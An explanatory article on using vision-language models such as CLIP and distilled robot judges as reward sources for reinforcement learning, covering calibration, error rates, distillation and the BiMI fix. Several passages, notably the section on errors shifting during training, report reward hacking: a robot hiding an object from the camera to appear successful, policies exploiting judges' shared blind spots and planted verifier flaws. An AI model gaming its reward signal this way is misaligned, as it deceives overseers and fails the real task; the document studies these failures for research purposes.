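# Training agents on feedback from vision-language models: what better judges offer and what their errors do

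## How a model's judgement becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images or video together with text, can supply the reward by comparing a recording of the agent with a written description of the task. How well this works depends on how often the model judges correctly and on what the agent learns from the model's errors.

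### A robot, a mug and a drawer

A household robot might be told to "put the mug in the drawer and close it". Its policy turns camera images into arm movements, and training changes only the policy. A rollout, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the first image to the moment the robot stops. During or after each rollout, the training algorithm receives a reward and shifts the policy towards actions that received higher rewards than usual. Early in training, nearly every rollout fails, so the policy improves only if the rare good rollouts receive higher rewards than the bad ones.

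In a simulator those numbers are easy to get. The program stores the position of the mug and the opening of the drawer, and a few lines of code can compute a ground-truth reward from them. In a real kitchen, an engineer would have to write a function that computes the reward from the robot's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty of doing this for two similar chores, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple function that roughly captures the aim often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Even a successful function takes time to write. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the same project, reports that two hours of work on a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip produced a less elegant flip than the one the robot learned from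 under an hour of human comparisons.

People can grade the robot instead, but not every second of its practice, which may run to hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and used the answers to train a reward model, whose output serves as the agent's reward in training. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Labelling for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing. That is cheap for one game, but a household robot may need new labels for each new chore, room or camera position.

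### From human raters to vision-language models

Language-model researchers then replaced most of the human raters with another model. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which a capable language model supervises a second one and humans contribute only a short list of principles. The mathematics of training is the same as with human grades.

By 2022 several groups had tried using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, as a source of rewards for simulated robots and for Minecraft. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) instead used Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images and video in words. Flamingo was shown an eight-frame clip and asked a yes-or-no question about whether the agent had succeeded, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left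 of the sofa?"

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Flamingo on human annotations from a simulated house full of toys and furniture, a real robot arm, and first-person videos of people. The house alone supplied 546,887 training trajectories. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a detector that always answers "no" gets 50% however rare success is. The Flamingo model did better than detectors others had designed specifically for the house and the arm when the tests differed from the training data, with unfamiliar instructions in the house and with new camera angles or distracting objects around the arm. The first-person videos were harder. Later the same year, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*,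 took the reward directly from CLIP, without human labels or fine-tuning.

### What a judge can return

From here on, "judge" means a foundation model that scores, compares or comments on an agent's rollouts. Its feedback comes in several forms, which differ in how much information they give the learner.

CLIP maps the camera image and the sentence "a mug in a closed drawer" to two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is the agent's reward at that step. This similarity score can be computed at every step without asking the model a question, but it doesn't show when the task is done.

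A preference records which of two rollouts is better. Christiano and colleagues chose this form because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Preferences are only relative, so both rollouts in a pair may have left the mug on the counter. A success verdict judges each rollout against an absolute standard, as a yes or no or as a probability of success, but it treats a robot that dropped the mug one centimetre from the drawer the same as one that never moved. A progress score, for instance from 1 to 5, separates those two failures, so the policy can be rewarded for improving before its first success. Progress scores are harder to give, because the judge must grade degrees of failure.

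The richest form of feedback is a written comment, such as "the gripper closed before it reached the handle". Training algorithms work with numbers, so the comment has to be converted first. In *LaGEA* (2025), a system for simulated manipulation tasks, a small VLM writes structured feedback on the robot's attempts, and the language model GPT-2 encodes the text for use in training.

### Two places where distillation occurs

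Distillation means training a model that is smaller or needs less compute to reproduce what a larger one supplies. It can happen twice between a judge and an agent. First, a large model labels a set of rollouts, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce the labels. The policy then trains on the reward model's output, so the judge's standard of success shapes the agent's behaviour.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) carries out one half of the process for robots, using judges' labels to help train a reward model. The open, 27-billion-parameter model takes an instruction and ten frames of an attempt and returns a probability of success. Of its 52,598 training episodes, 10,216 carry labels from frontier models. Chen kept such an episode only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both put the chance of success at 90% or more, or both at 10% or less, and discarded it if Claude Opus 5.5's verdict was available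 and disagreed.

Agreement of this kind filters out mistakes that only one teacher makes, but not those the teachers share, which may be numerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers for language models, cites a result in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. The shared mistakes then reach the policy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a reward from AI feedback inherits the supervising model's blind spots, and the policy can learn to cater to them. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that in robotics, too, whatever the model supplies, including its errors, becomes part of what the learner optimizes.

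### The argument for model feedback

Many researchers nevertheless expect the method to improve. Their argument has three premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true, and each needs different evidence.

One premise is that judging is easier than acting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes this for many, though not all, of the tasks people care about. The evaluator looks only at the outcome, and the learning algorithm must work out which movements produced it. If the premise holds, a model that can't control a robot gripper can still be used to train one that can. Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks whose whole output is a yes or a no, where checking the answer may be as hard as producing it unless the agent must also explain it.

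A more ordinary exception with robots is that the evidence may be out of sight. Once the drawer is shut, the final image is the same whether the mug is inside it or on the floor behind the counter. When Chen gave RoboJev only final frames from unfamiliar laboratories, it ranked a random success above a random failure 78% of the time, compared with 89% when it had ten frames. Humans have this difficulty too. An annotator for the same project watched 200 community robot videos and could not determine the outcome of 65. Testing the premise requires rollouts with known outcomes on tasks that the judging model cannot perform itself. Some of these rollouts should come from policies that have already trained against that judge.

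The argument also assumes that judges will improve as VLMs do, without new reward engineering. The next general-purpose VLM would recognize a mug in a drawer better than the last, so nobody would have to work on a reward for that task. Rocamonde and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were better reward models, and they expected most of the remaining limitations to disappear as VLMs grew. The direct test is to train the same policy with the same algorithm under a series of judges and compare the true success rates. Accuracy on stored examples is weaker evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier of mathematical answers was far more accurate than its rival as a classifier but added only 0.8 points when it served as the reward.

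The labels, prompts and thresholds that each new task required show whether it needed new engineering, and the results are mixed. Chen's robot-specific training brought no measurable gain in unfamiliar laboratories over the model it started from, which favours relying on general ability. But Dong and colleagues describe World-Env, a system in which a VLM judges a robot policy's imagined rollouts. With prompting alone, the VLM helped little and could impair learning on harder tasks. Its feedback became useful only after training on labelled rollouts.

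The remaining premise is that a slow, expensive judge can be distilled into a fast, cheap one. Without distillation, the best judges may be too slow or too expensive for the volume of practice that reinforcement learning needs. RoboJev shows that a distilled judge can run quickly and cheaply. It takes about a quarter of a second per verdict, and Chen estimates that 1,000 verdicts cost $0.19 in computing, excluding the cost of handling the video. A harder test is to compare student and teacher on rollouts unlike the student's training data, and then to compare policies trained with each. On 268 held-out attempts by a familiar type of robot, RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy and its teacher Astra 93.3%, a difference within the margin of error. On the 80 of those attempts from two tasks absent from RoboJev's robot training, RoboJev scored 92.5% and Astra 96.3%, although Astra was given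 only four frames. Chen has not yet measured what a policy learns from RoboJev's verdicts, so the comparison between trained policies, which matters most for the premise, is still missing.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong confidence

A judge makes a false positive error if it rewards the rollout when the mug is on the counter, and a false negative error if it withholds the reward when the mug is in the closed drawer. The false-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the judge rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful rollouts to which it denies a reward.

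A false positive teaches the policy to repeat a bad attempt, while a false negative wastes a good one. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which studied VLM rewards for instruction-following agents, found that false positives hurt the agents more than false negatives did. In its experiments on the video game Montezuma, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received the learned reward even for falling off cliffs.

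False positives can also accumulate across the clips in an episode. For the simulated house, Du and colleagues counted an episode as a success if any clip in it looked successful. With ten clips per episode and an independent 2% chance of a false positive on each, this rule would accept 18% of failed episodes, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Many judges attach a confidence to the verdict, and confidence can be wrong in its own way. A judge is calibrated if, for every value p,

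P(success | confidence = p) = p.

Of the rollouts it rates at 80%, then, 80% are successes. The usual summary of the departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the rollouts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of rollouts:

ECE = Σ (rollouts in bin ÷ all rollouts) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

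Suppose a judge gives 100 rollouts a score of 0.8 and 60 of them succeed, then gives another 100 a score of 0.1 and 10 of them succeed. The gaps between score and success rate are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of rollouts, is 0.1.

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the judge ranks successes above failures, regardless of the exact scores. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A judge that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. If a policy succeeds half the time, a judge that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but useless as a reward, because it scores successes and failures the same.

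Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, rescales a model's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change classification accuracy. For a yes-or-no judge, it doesn't change the ranking either. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee better calibration. In the image classifiers studied in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), miscalibration grew even as classification error fell. This is a reason for caution about the premise that judges improve with general progress, since they may become more accurate without becoming better calibrated.

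RoboJev shows both properties in a working judge. On the familiar type of robot, its AUROC was 0.993 and its ECE was 0.032. In unfamiliar laboratories, the AUROC fell to 0.890, which still indicates a useful ranking, while the ECE rose to 0.148. The model was often underconfident there, giving probabilities below the actual success rate.

The model that Chen started from ranked rollouts on the familiar robot almost as well as RoboJev, with an AUROC of 0.979, but its ECE was 0.114 and its balanced accuracy was only 88.1%, seven points below RoboJev's. A probability above 0.5 counted as a success for both models, and that was probably the wrong cut-off for the starting model. Training an agent on yes-or-no rewards made from such probabilities also requires choosing a threshold. If the probability itself is used as the reward, any miscalibration carries over into the reward.

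### One judge at different success rates

Even with fixed error rates, a judge's approval does not always mean the same thing. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successful rollouts and 20% of failed ones, and the robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are successes, and the judge accepts 47.5 of them on average. It also accepts 190 of the 950 failures. Only 47.5 of the 237.5 accepted rollouts, or 20%, are real successes. In general, for a success rate s, the share is

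0.95s ÷ (0.95s + 0.20(1 − s)).

| Success rate of the policy | Accepted per 1,000 rollouts | Real successes among the accepted | Real successes among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 237.5 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 350 | 54% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 575 | 83% | 6% |
| 90% | 875 | 98% | 36% |

The judge's approval is therefore least trustworthy early in training, when accurate feedback would help the policy most. Its rejections become less reliable as the policy improves. At the start, almost every rejected rollout is a real failure, but once the policy succeeds nine times in ten, more than a third of the rejected rollouts are successes. The example also shows why a judge's calibration depends on the rollouts it is judging. A judge that gave every acceptance 83% confidence would be well calibrated on those acceptances at a 50% success rate, but badly overconfident at 5%.

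The effect on learning depends on how the training uses the verdicts. Some methods keep the accepted rollouts and train the policy to imitate them. With the judge in the example and a 5% success rate, four out of five of these rollouts would be failures, but the share of successes would still be four times higher than in the unfiltered data. Dong and colleagues' SOAR system used this method on five real robots. Only 63% of the rollouts its VLM accepted were successes, but retraining on them still improved the policy. The judge in the example would reach 63% once the policy succeeded about a quarter of the time.

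Other algorithms compare each rollout with the average of its group. In the example, the average reward at a 5% success rate is about 0.24. A success earns 0.95 on average and a failure 0.20, so on average successes gain weight and failures lose a little, even though many individual failures were rewarded. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when language models learn from unreliable checkers, the direction of learning depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If J is positive, correct behaviour eventually dominates and the errors only slow learning. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Here J is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, well above zero, at any success rate. The paper's code-generation experiments reproduced the boundary at zero.

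The result is reassuring about random mistakes, but it has two limits. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. And the theory assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a rollout succeeded. This holds for a judge that accepts one failure in five at random, but not for one that accepts every failure in which the gripper hides the mug from the camera, even if those make up exactly a fifth of all failures.

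### Errors move as the policy learns

The policy can learn to hide the mug. OpenAI reported an early case from training with human evaluators, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The evaluators had presumably made few such mistakes when judging the untrained robot's clumsy attempts, but training reinforced the hand position that misled them.

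Training thus changes which failures occur, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they fitted a reward model only to behaviour from the start of a run. The reward model captured only part of the video game Pong, and training moved the agent towards behaviour where the missing part mattered. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

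Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one set of controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a planted flaw gave a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A policy also has to find a flaw by chance before training can reinforce exploiting it, so a judge that is safe for a weak policy may be unsafe for a stronger one.

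A judge can become less accurate even when nothing is trying to fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for the weak models and 83% for the strong ones. This comparison was between different models, outside any training run, so it suggests what may happen during training but doesn't prove it. If the false-positive rate of the judge in the mug-and-drawer example rose from 20% to 83%, J would fall from 0.75 to 0.12. At a 50% success rate, about 53% of the accepted rollouts would be real successes, compared with 83% in the table.

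Christiano and colleagues responded by collecting human comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model continued to learn from the policy's latest behaviour. A frozen VLM isn't updated during training. Lindner and colleagues called the robustness of VLM rewards to optimization pressure the first major open question about the method.

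## CLIP as a reward function

In 2023 two groups showed that CLIP's similarity scores were enough to train agents on tasks described in a sentence. A year later another group trained agents with CLIP rewards in harder games, and they did worse than agents trained without those rewards. Much more capable judges have since replaced CLIP, but the early experiments produced both the scaling argument and a serious objection to it.

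### From caption matching to reward

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in one space. Training on a large collection of captioned images moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. A sentence about a kneeling robot should then be near pictures of kneeling robots, including pictures not in the training data.

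As the agent practised in a simulator, Rocamonde and colleagues stored the camera images and regularly passed a batch of them through the image network. The task sentence needed encoding only once. With g for the sentence's vector and x for the image's vector, the cosine reward is

R = (g · x) ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖x‖).

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then used this number in place of the simulator's own reward.

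Much of the similarity has nothing to do with the task. A picture of a standing humanoid fits "a humanoid robot kneeling" fairly well, because it does show a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore proposed an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, which adds a second sentence describing the scene in its default state, here simply "a humanoid robot". Call its vector b, scale all three vectors to length 1, and draw the straight line through b and g. If proj(x) is the point on that line nearest to x, the corrected reward is

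R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(x) + (1 − α) x − g‖².

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, since ‖x − g‖² = 2 − 2(g · x) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" affects the reward. The formula then ignores anything at right angles to that line, which might include the colour of the floor but also something relevant to kneeling, so Rocamonde and colleagues treated α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

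### Poses for a simulated humanoid

They began with two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. In both, they first removed the rule that ends an episode early, because an early ending gives the agent information about success. With that rule in place, any positive reward would have taught the agent to balance the pole. Using CLIP's reward, the agent solved the pole task. It solved the car task only after they redrew the plain line-art hill and car with realistic textures, presumably because CLIP was trained mostly on photographs.

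The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, most of which had no existing reward function. The researchers described each pose in one sentence and used the first description they tried. For the splits it was "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits". They trained for 10 million steps, and for each pose they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One author watched 100 episodes of 100 steps each and estimated how much of each episode the robot spent in the pose. Kneeling, for instance, required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

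Five poses reached a 100% success rate: kneeling, the lotus position, the splits, standing up and raising both arms. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg stayed at 0%. The humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that CLIP could not distinguish them from it. They reworded the sentences and retuned the training, but neither brought a major improvement. Adding the baseline sentence, which they had not used for the headline results, didn't bring one either, and strong settings of α made these three poses worse.

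Using a single rater who is also an author is a weak way to evaluate the policies, as the paper acknowledges, but the gap between 0% and 100% on a visible pose leaves little room for bias. The researchers picked each policy by its CLIP reward, before any human rating. This makes the five successes more informative, because they show that the behaviour CLIP scored highest in those tasks was the intended behaviour.

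The method needed some engineering of the scene rather than the reward. With the simulator's standard graphics, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view of the robot raised it to 100%.

### The largest model and the other three

Rocamonde and colleagues then repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes. Policies trained on rewards from the three smaller models never succeeded. Policies trained on rewards from the fourth, ViT-bigG-14, which was the largest public CLIP model at the time, succeeded in every episode.

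They also measured the rewards without training a policy, using the EPIC distance, a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. For a task in which every state either is or isn't the goal, it reduces to

D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2),

where ρ is the correlation between CLIP's reward and a human's yes-or-no labels. That correlation depends on how far apart CLIP puts the two groups of images, relative to the overall spread of its scores:

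ρ = (standard deviation of labels ÷ standard deviation of rewards) × (mean reward in goal states − mean reward elsewhere).

Suppose half the images show kneeling, and CLIP's scores average 0.30 for those images and 0.26 for the rest, with an overall standard deviation of 0.04. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation ρ is 0.5 and the distance D is also 0.5. A perfect reward would have a distance of 0, and a reward unrelated to the labels would have a distance of about 0.71.

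The measured distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, roughly with the logarithm of their size, but the policy's success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A researcher with only the distance curve could have predicted that a larger model would give a better reward, but not which model would first produce a policy that could kneel.

The comparison covers one pose and two training runs per model, so it is weak evidence for a general law. The labelled images also came from a training run with the largest model, so they don't show how a small model scored the odd positions that a policy reached when trained on that small model's reward, which are the scores that would explain the failures.

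### A yes-or-no reward at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, wanted a reward that would also signal the end of a task, for a single agent that could pursue thousands of different goals. They compared each image with the description of the current goal and also with descriptions of other goals, and turned the similarities into a probability:

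p(goal) = exp(x · g ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(x · g′ ÷ τ).

The sum runs over the current goal and the alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences count. If p exceeded a threshold β, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise it received 0.

Suppose the goal is to open Gmail and there are nine other apps. A screenshot has a similarity of 0.30 to the Gmail description and 0.25 to each of the others. With τ = 0.01, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 9e⁻⁵), or about 94%. The formula turns a small gap into a high probability, and like the baseline sentence it cancels whatever all the descriptions have in common. Because it depends only on the differences, similarities of 0.15 and 0.10 would also give 94%, so an image that fits none of the descriptions well can still earn the reward. The method also needs a list of alternatives, which Baumli and colleagues took from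 goals they knew the agent could achieve.

They tested it in two settings. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, the agent swiped and tapped to open one of ten common apps. A harder version added fifty less familiar apps. They trained the agents only on CLIP's reward and used the simulators' ground-truth reward to evaluate them on goals held out from training.

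As the agents earned more reward from CLIP, their true reward also rose, although a steady gap remained between the two. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never fell while CLIP's kept rising. Reward hacking might still have appeared with longer training.

They then varied the size of the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models judged stored Playhouse episodes more accurately, identifying more of the successes at the same share of false alarms among accepted episodes. Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned more true reward. This directly tested the premise that more accurate reward models produce better agents, which held within this family of models. The prompts still had to be adapted to each domain because wording mattered. On the phone, a description of the finished state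 ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than a command to open the app, probably because image captions are usually descriptions and seldom commands.

From these results, Baumli and colleagues suggested that better VLMs might make it possible to train generalist agents in rich visual environments without fine-tuning the reward model for a task or domain. Rocamonde and colleagues were at least as hopeful, because they could trace every failure they saw to a known weakness of CLIP, such as poor spatial reasoning. But they expected that as tasks became more complex, a single sentence would capture less of what the user wants, so even a model that interpreted the sentence perfectly would reward the wrong thing. For such tasks, they recommended that the user first clarify the goal in a dialogue with the model, and that people monitor the trained agents independently of the reward.

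### Three games in which the reward hurt

One image is usually enough to tell whether a robot is kneeling. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by Sukai Huang and three colleagues, examined longer tasks in which an agent has to carry out a list of instructions in order. For Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with ladders, ropes and locked doors, Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions by hand. In Minigrid, a world of simple coloured shapes, the agent had to visit several objects in the right sequence. In Crafter, a survival game, the instructions led to a diamond.

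Huang and colleagues used two existing methods for getting rewards from CLIP. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest image, and ELLM- compares it with a run of recent images. Because the games look nothing like photographs, they first fine-tuned CLIP on expert play, using 80,000 behaviour-instruction pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma. Every agent received the game's own reward, which comes only at the goal. For comparison, some agents received no other reward, and others received a novelty bonus from DEIR, an exploration method that does not use the instructions.

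The scores in the table combine the success rates on the individual instructions and can be compared only within a column. BiMI is the fix that Huang and colleagues proposed.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
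| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Agents trained with the original CLIP rewards scored below the novelty-driven agents in all three games. They also scored below the agents with no added reward, though only barely in Montezuma. In Minigrid, adding the CLIP reward to the novelty bonus cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9.

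The Crafter results are the weakest evidence against CLIP. A fixed list of instructions suits the game poorly, and this one didn't cover what to do when zombies attack. No agent that followed the list matched the plain agent, whichever reward it used, so the instructions explain part of the poor performance.

A reward model can do well on stored examples and still train a poor agent. For Crafter, 98% of the pairs that the fine-tuned Pixl2R model accepted in testing were real matches, but the agent trained with it did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the test data and what the agent meets in play, where false positives were common. An untrained agent gets into situations that an expert player never enters.

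### What the cosine misses

Huang and colleagues trace many of the false positives to two faults in the cosine similarity between a behaviour and an instruction, one of which they call state entanglement. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may lie close together even though the actions lead to different states. If they do, the agent is rewarded for taking the wrong pill and has to undo its mistake or start again.

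The other fault, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several parts. "Tidy the room before leaving" requires two actions in a given order. A behaviour that includes only one of them, or both in the wrong order, may still have an embedding close to that of the instruction. In Montezuma, agents favoured the easiest movements that earned a reward, such as walking in the right direction, and neglected the well-timed jumps.

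To test for both faults, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of images and instructions so that they no longer matched. They reversed the order of the images, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two joined tasks, or cut one out. The models still gave many of these pairs high scores, even though the researchers had included similar pairs as counterexamples when fine-tuning CLIP.

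The games' original reward schemes made matters worse. An agent received its similarity score as reward at every step until the scores for an instruction added up to 2.0, and then the system moved on to the next instruction. An agent that scored 0.25 at every step would reach 2.0 in eight steps without completing the action. Rewarding every step did no harm when the task was to kneel, because the agent had to hold the pose, but it does harm when the agent has to complete an action, as in "jump to grab the key".

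### False positives against false negatives

Both kinds of error affected these agents, so their scores can't show which kind did the damage. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced CLIP with artificial judges that had access to the game's internal state, and added errors deliberately. One judge made only false negatives, leaving some share of the correct subgoals unrewarded. Another made only false positives. It rewarded every correct subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at irrelevant places covering some share of the map. The false positives hurt the agents more. However, ten per cent of the map probably contains many more places than ten per cent of the subgoals, so the agents with false positives may have met more errors.

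A second experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma, avoids that problem by comparing complete reward schemes. All the agents received a novelty bonus from random network distillation.

- With the bonus alone, the agents reached the exit in every run. Huang and colleagues regard this as the extreme case of false negatives, since no instruction is ever rewarded.
- With a perfect judge added, they also always succeeded, and learned somewhat faster.
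- With a judge that paid a little for coming near each target, success fell to 73.3%. Falling off a cliff could bring the agent close enough to collect.
- With a judge that ignored the order of the instructions, success fell to 16.7%. The agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it.

In this setting, then, silence was better than a judge that paid for steps out of order.

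The paper also offers a theoretical reason. It treats the judge's reward as an estimate h(s) of a state's optimal value V\*(s), the discounted future reward that the best policy would collect from there. A false positive makes the estimate too high. The agent gets credit for having the key, say, when it still has to go back for it. An earlier theorem on this kind of guidance splits the gap between the best policy and the learned one into two parts, regret and bias. Regret depends on how well the algorithm learns from the reward it gets. Bias depends on the quality of the estimate h, and it can be no larger than a constant times A + B, where

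A = expected discounted sum of V\*(s) − h(s) along the best policy's path,

B = expected discounted sum of h(s) − Ṽ(s) along the agent's own path.

Ṽ(s) is the best value achievable under the modified reward. If the judge never overestimates, h never exceeds Ṽ, so B is zero or negative and only A matters. Underestimates increase A, but at most to the value it has when h is zero everywhere and the judge gives no guidance. That maximum depends on the task and doesn't change as the agent learns.

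Overestimates shrink A but can make B positive. B depends on which states the agent visits, and training steers the agent towards states with inflated estimates, which raises B further. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias then has no upper bound. If the reward is capped, B stays finite, but an agent that constantly visits overrated states can raise it to as much as 1 ÷ (1 − γ) times the largest overestimate, where γ is the discount factor. Huang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for Montezuma, so B could reach 100 times the largest overestimate.

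This argument compares worst cases, and an agent may do much better than the bound. The "consistently cautious" condition is also stricter than it sounds, because the estimate for a state must not exceed the best immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If a judge correctly gives one state 0.9 and then wrongly gives the next state 0, the first estimate breaks the condition, although the only error was a false negative. The theorem therefore supports using a judge that is cautious throughout, but gives weaker support for one that occasionally misses a success.

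Later experiments on language models show more clearly that false negatives are mild than that false positives are harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first nearly all correct answers went unrewarded. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, so the errors delayed its learning but didn't stop it. However, if a checker rejects everything from some domain, the model has nothing to learn from in that domain.

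*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives in programming, where faulty tests reward the same wrong program every time it appears. The small models in the study improved without drifting towards those programs, and the share of reward going to wrong code stayed flat. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some ranking mistakes are harmless or even useful for this kind of training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a partly correct attempt can help exploration, and that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives. Their result seems to apply mainly to long tasks with rare rewards, where an agent that settles for an easy false reward may never find the real one.

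### BiMI: paying once and paying less for the commonplace

The fix they proposed, BiMI (binary mutual information), makes the judge stricter about giving rewards. It first collects the similarity scores of known matches between behaviour and instruction, and sets a threshold q that about 90% of them exceed. An agent that passes the threshold gets a single reward and the system moves on to the next instruction, so small rewards no longer accumulate slowly. Setting q this way limits how many real successes the judge misses, but the number of false positives still depends on how many failures also score above q.

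BiMI then reduces the reward for instructions that the judge accepts suspiciously often. Let f be the share of time steps in the previous round of play at which the instruction's score passed the threshold. The reward is

R = max(1 − f, 0) if the score reaches q, and 0 otherwise.

If CLIP detects "climb the ladder" in 60% of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, a new detection gives a reward of only 0.40, compared with 0.95 for an instruction it detects in 5% of steps.

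Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved the Pixl2R agents' scores by 67% and the ELLM- agents' by 22%. Most of this came from Minigrid, where scores rose by 199% and 74%. In Montezuma they rose by 14% and 4%, and in Crafter they fell by 15% and 12%. An agent must drink repeatedly to survive in Crafter, and BiMI reduced the reward for doing so. Without the frequency penalty, the one-off threshold raised the Crafter scores slightly.

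BiMI by itself still did worse than the novelty bonus alone in every game. Combining the two clearly beat novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge, with 0.267 and 0.279 against 0.174, but roughly tied with it in Minigrid and remained far behind it in Crafter. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer, more reliable rewards gave the agent fixed points to aim for, while the novelty bonus kept it exploring between them. None of these agents came close to completing Montezuma's Revenge in their 8 million frames of training.

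### Faults that a better judge could inherit

Huang and colleagues used "VLM" to mean only models like CLIP, which encode the images and the sentence separately and then compare the results. A judge that generates text can process the instruction and the images together. It can distinguish a red pill from a blue one without relying on the distance between two sentence vectors, and a user can ask it whether the robot tidied the room before leaving. It may still get the order of events wrong, but for a different reason than CLIP. Using a single verdict at the end of a rollout also removes the repeated small rewards for almost doing the task.

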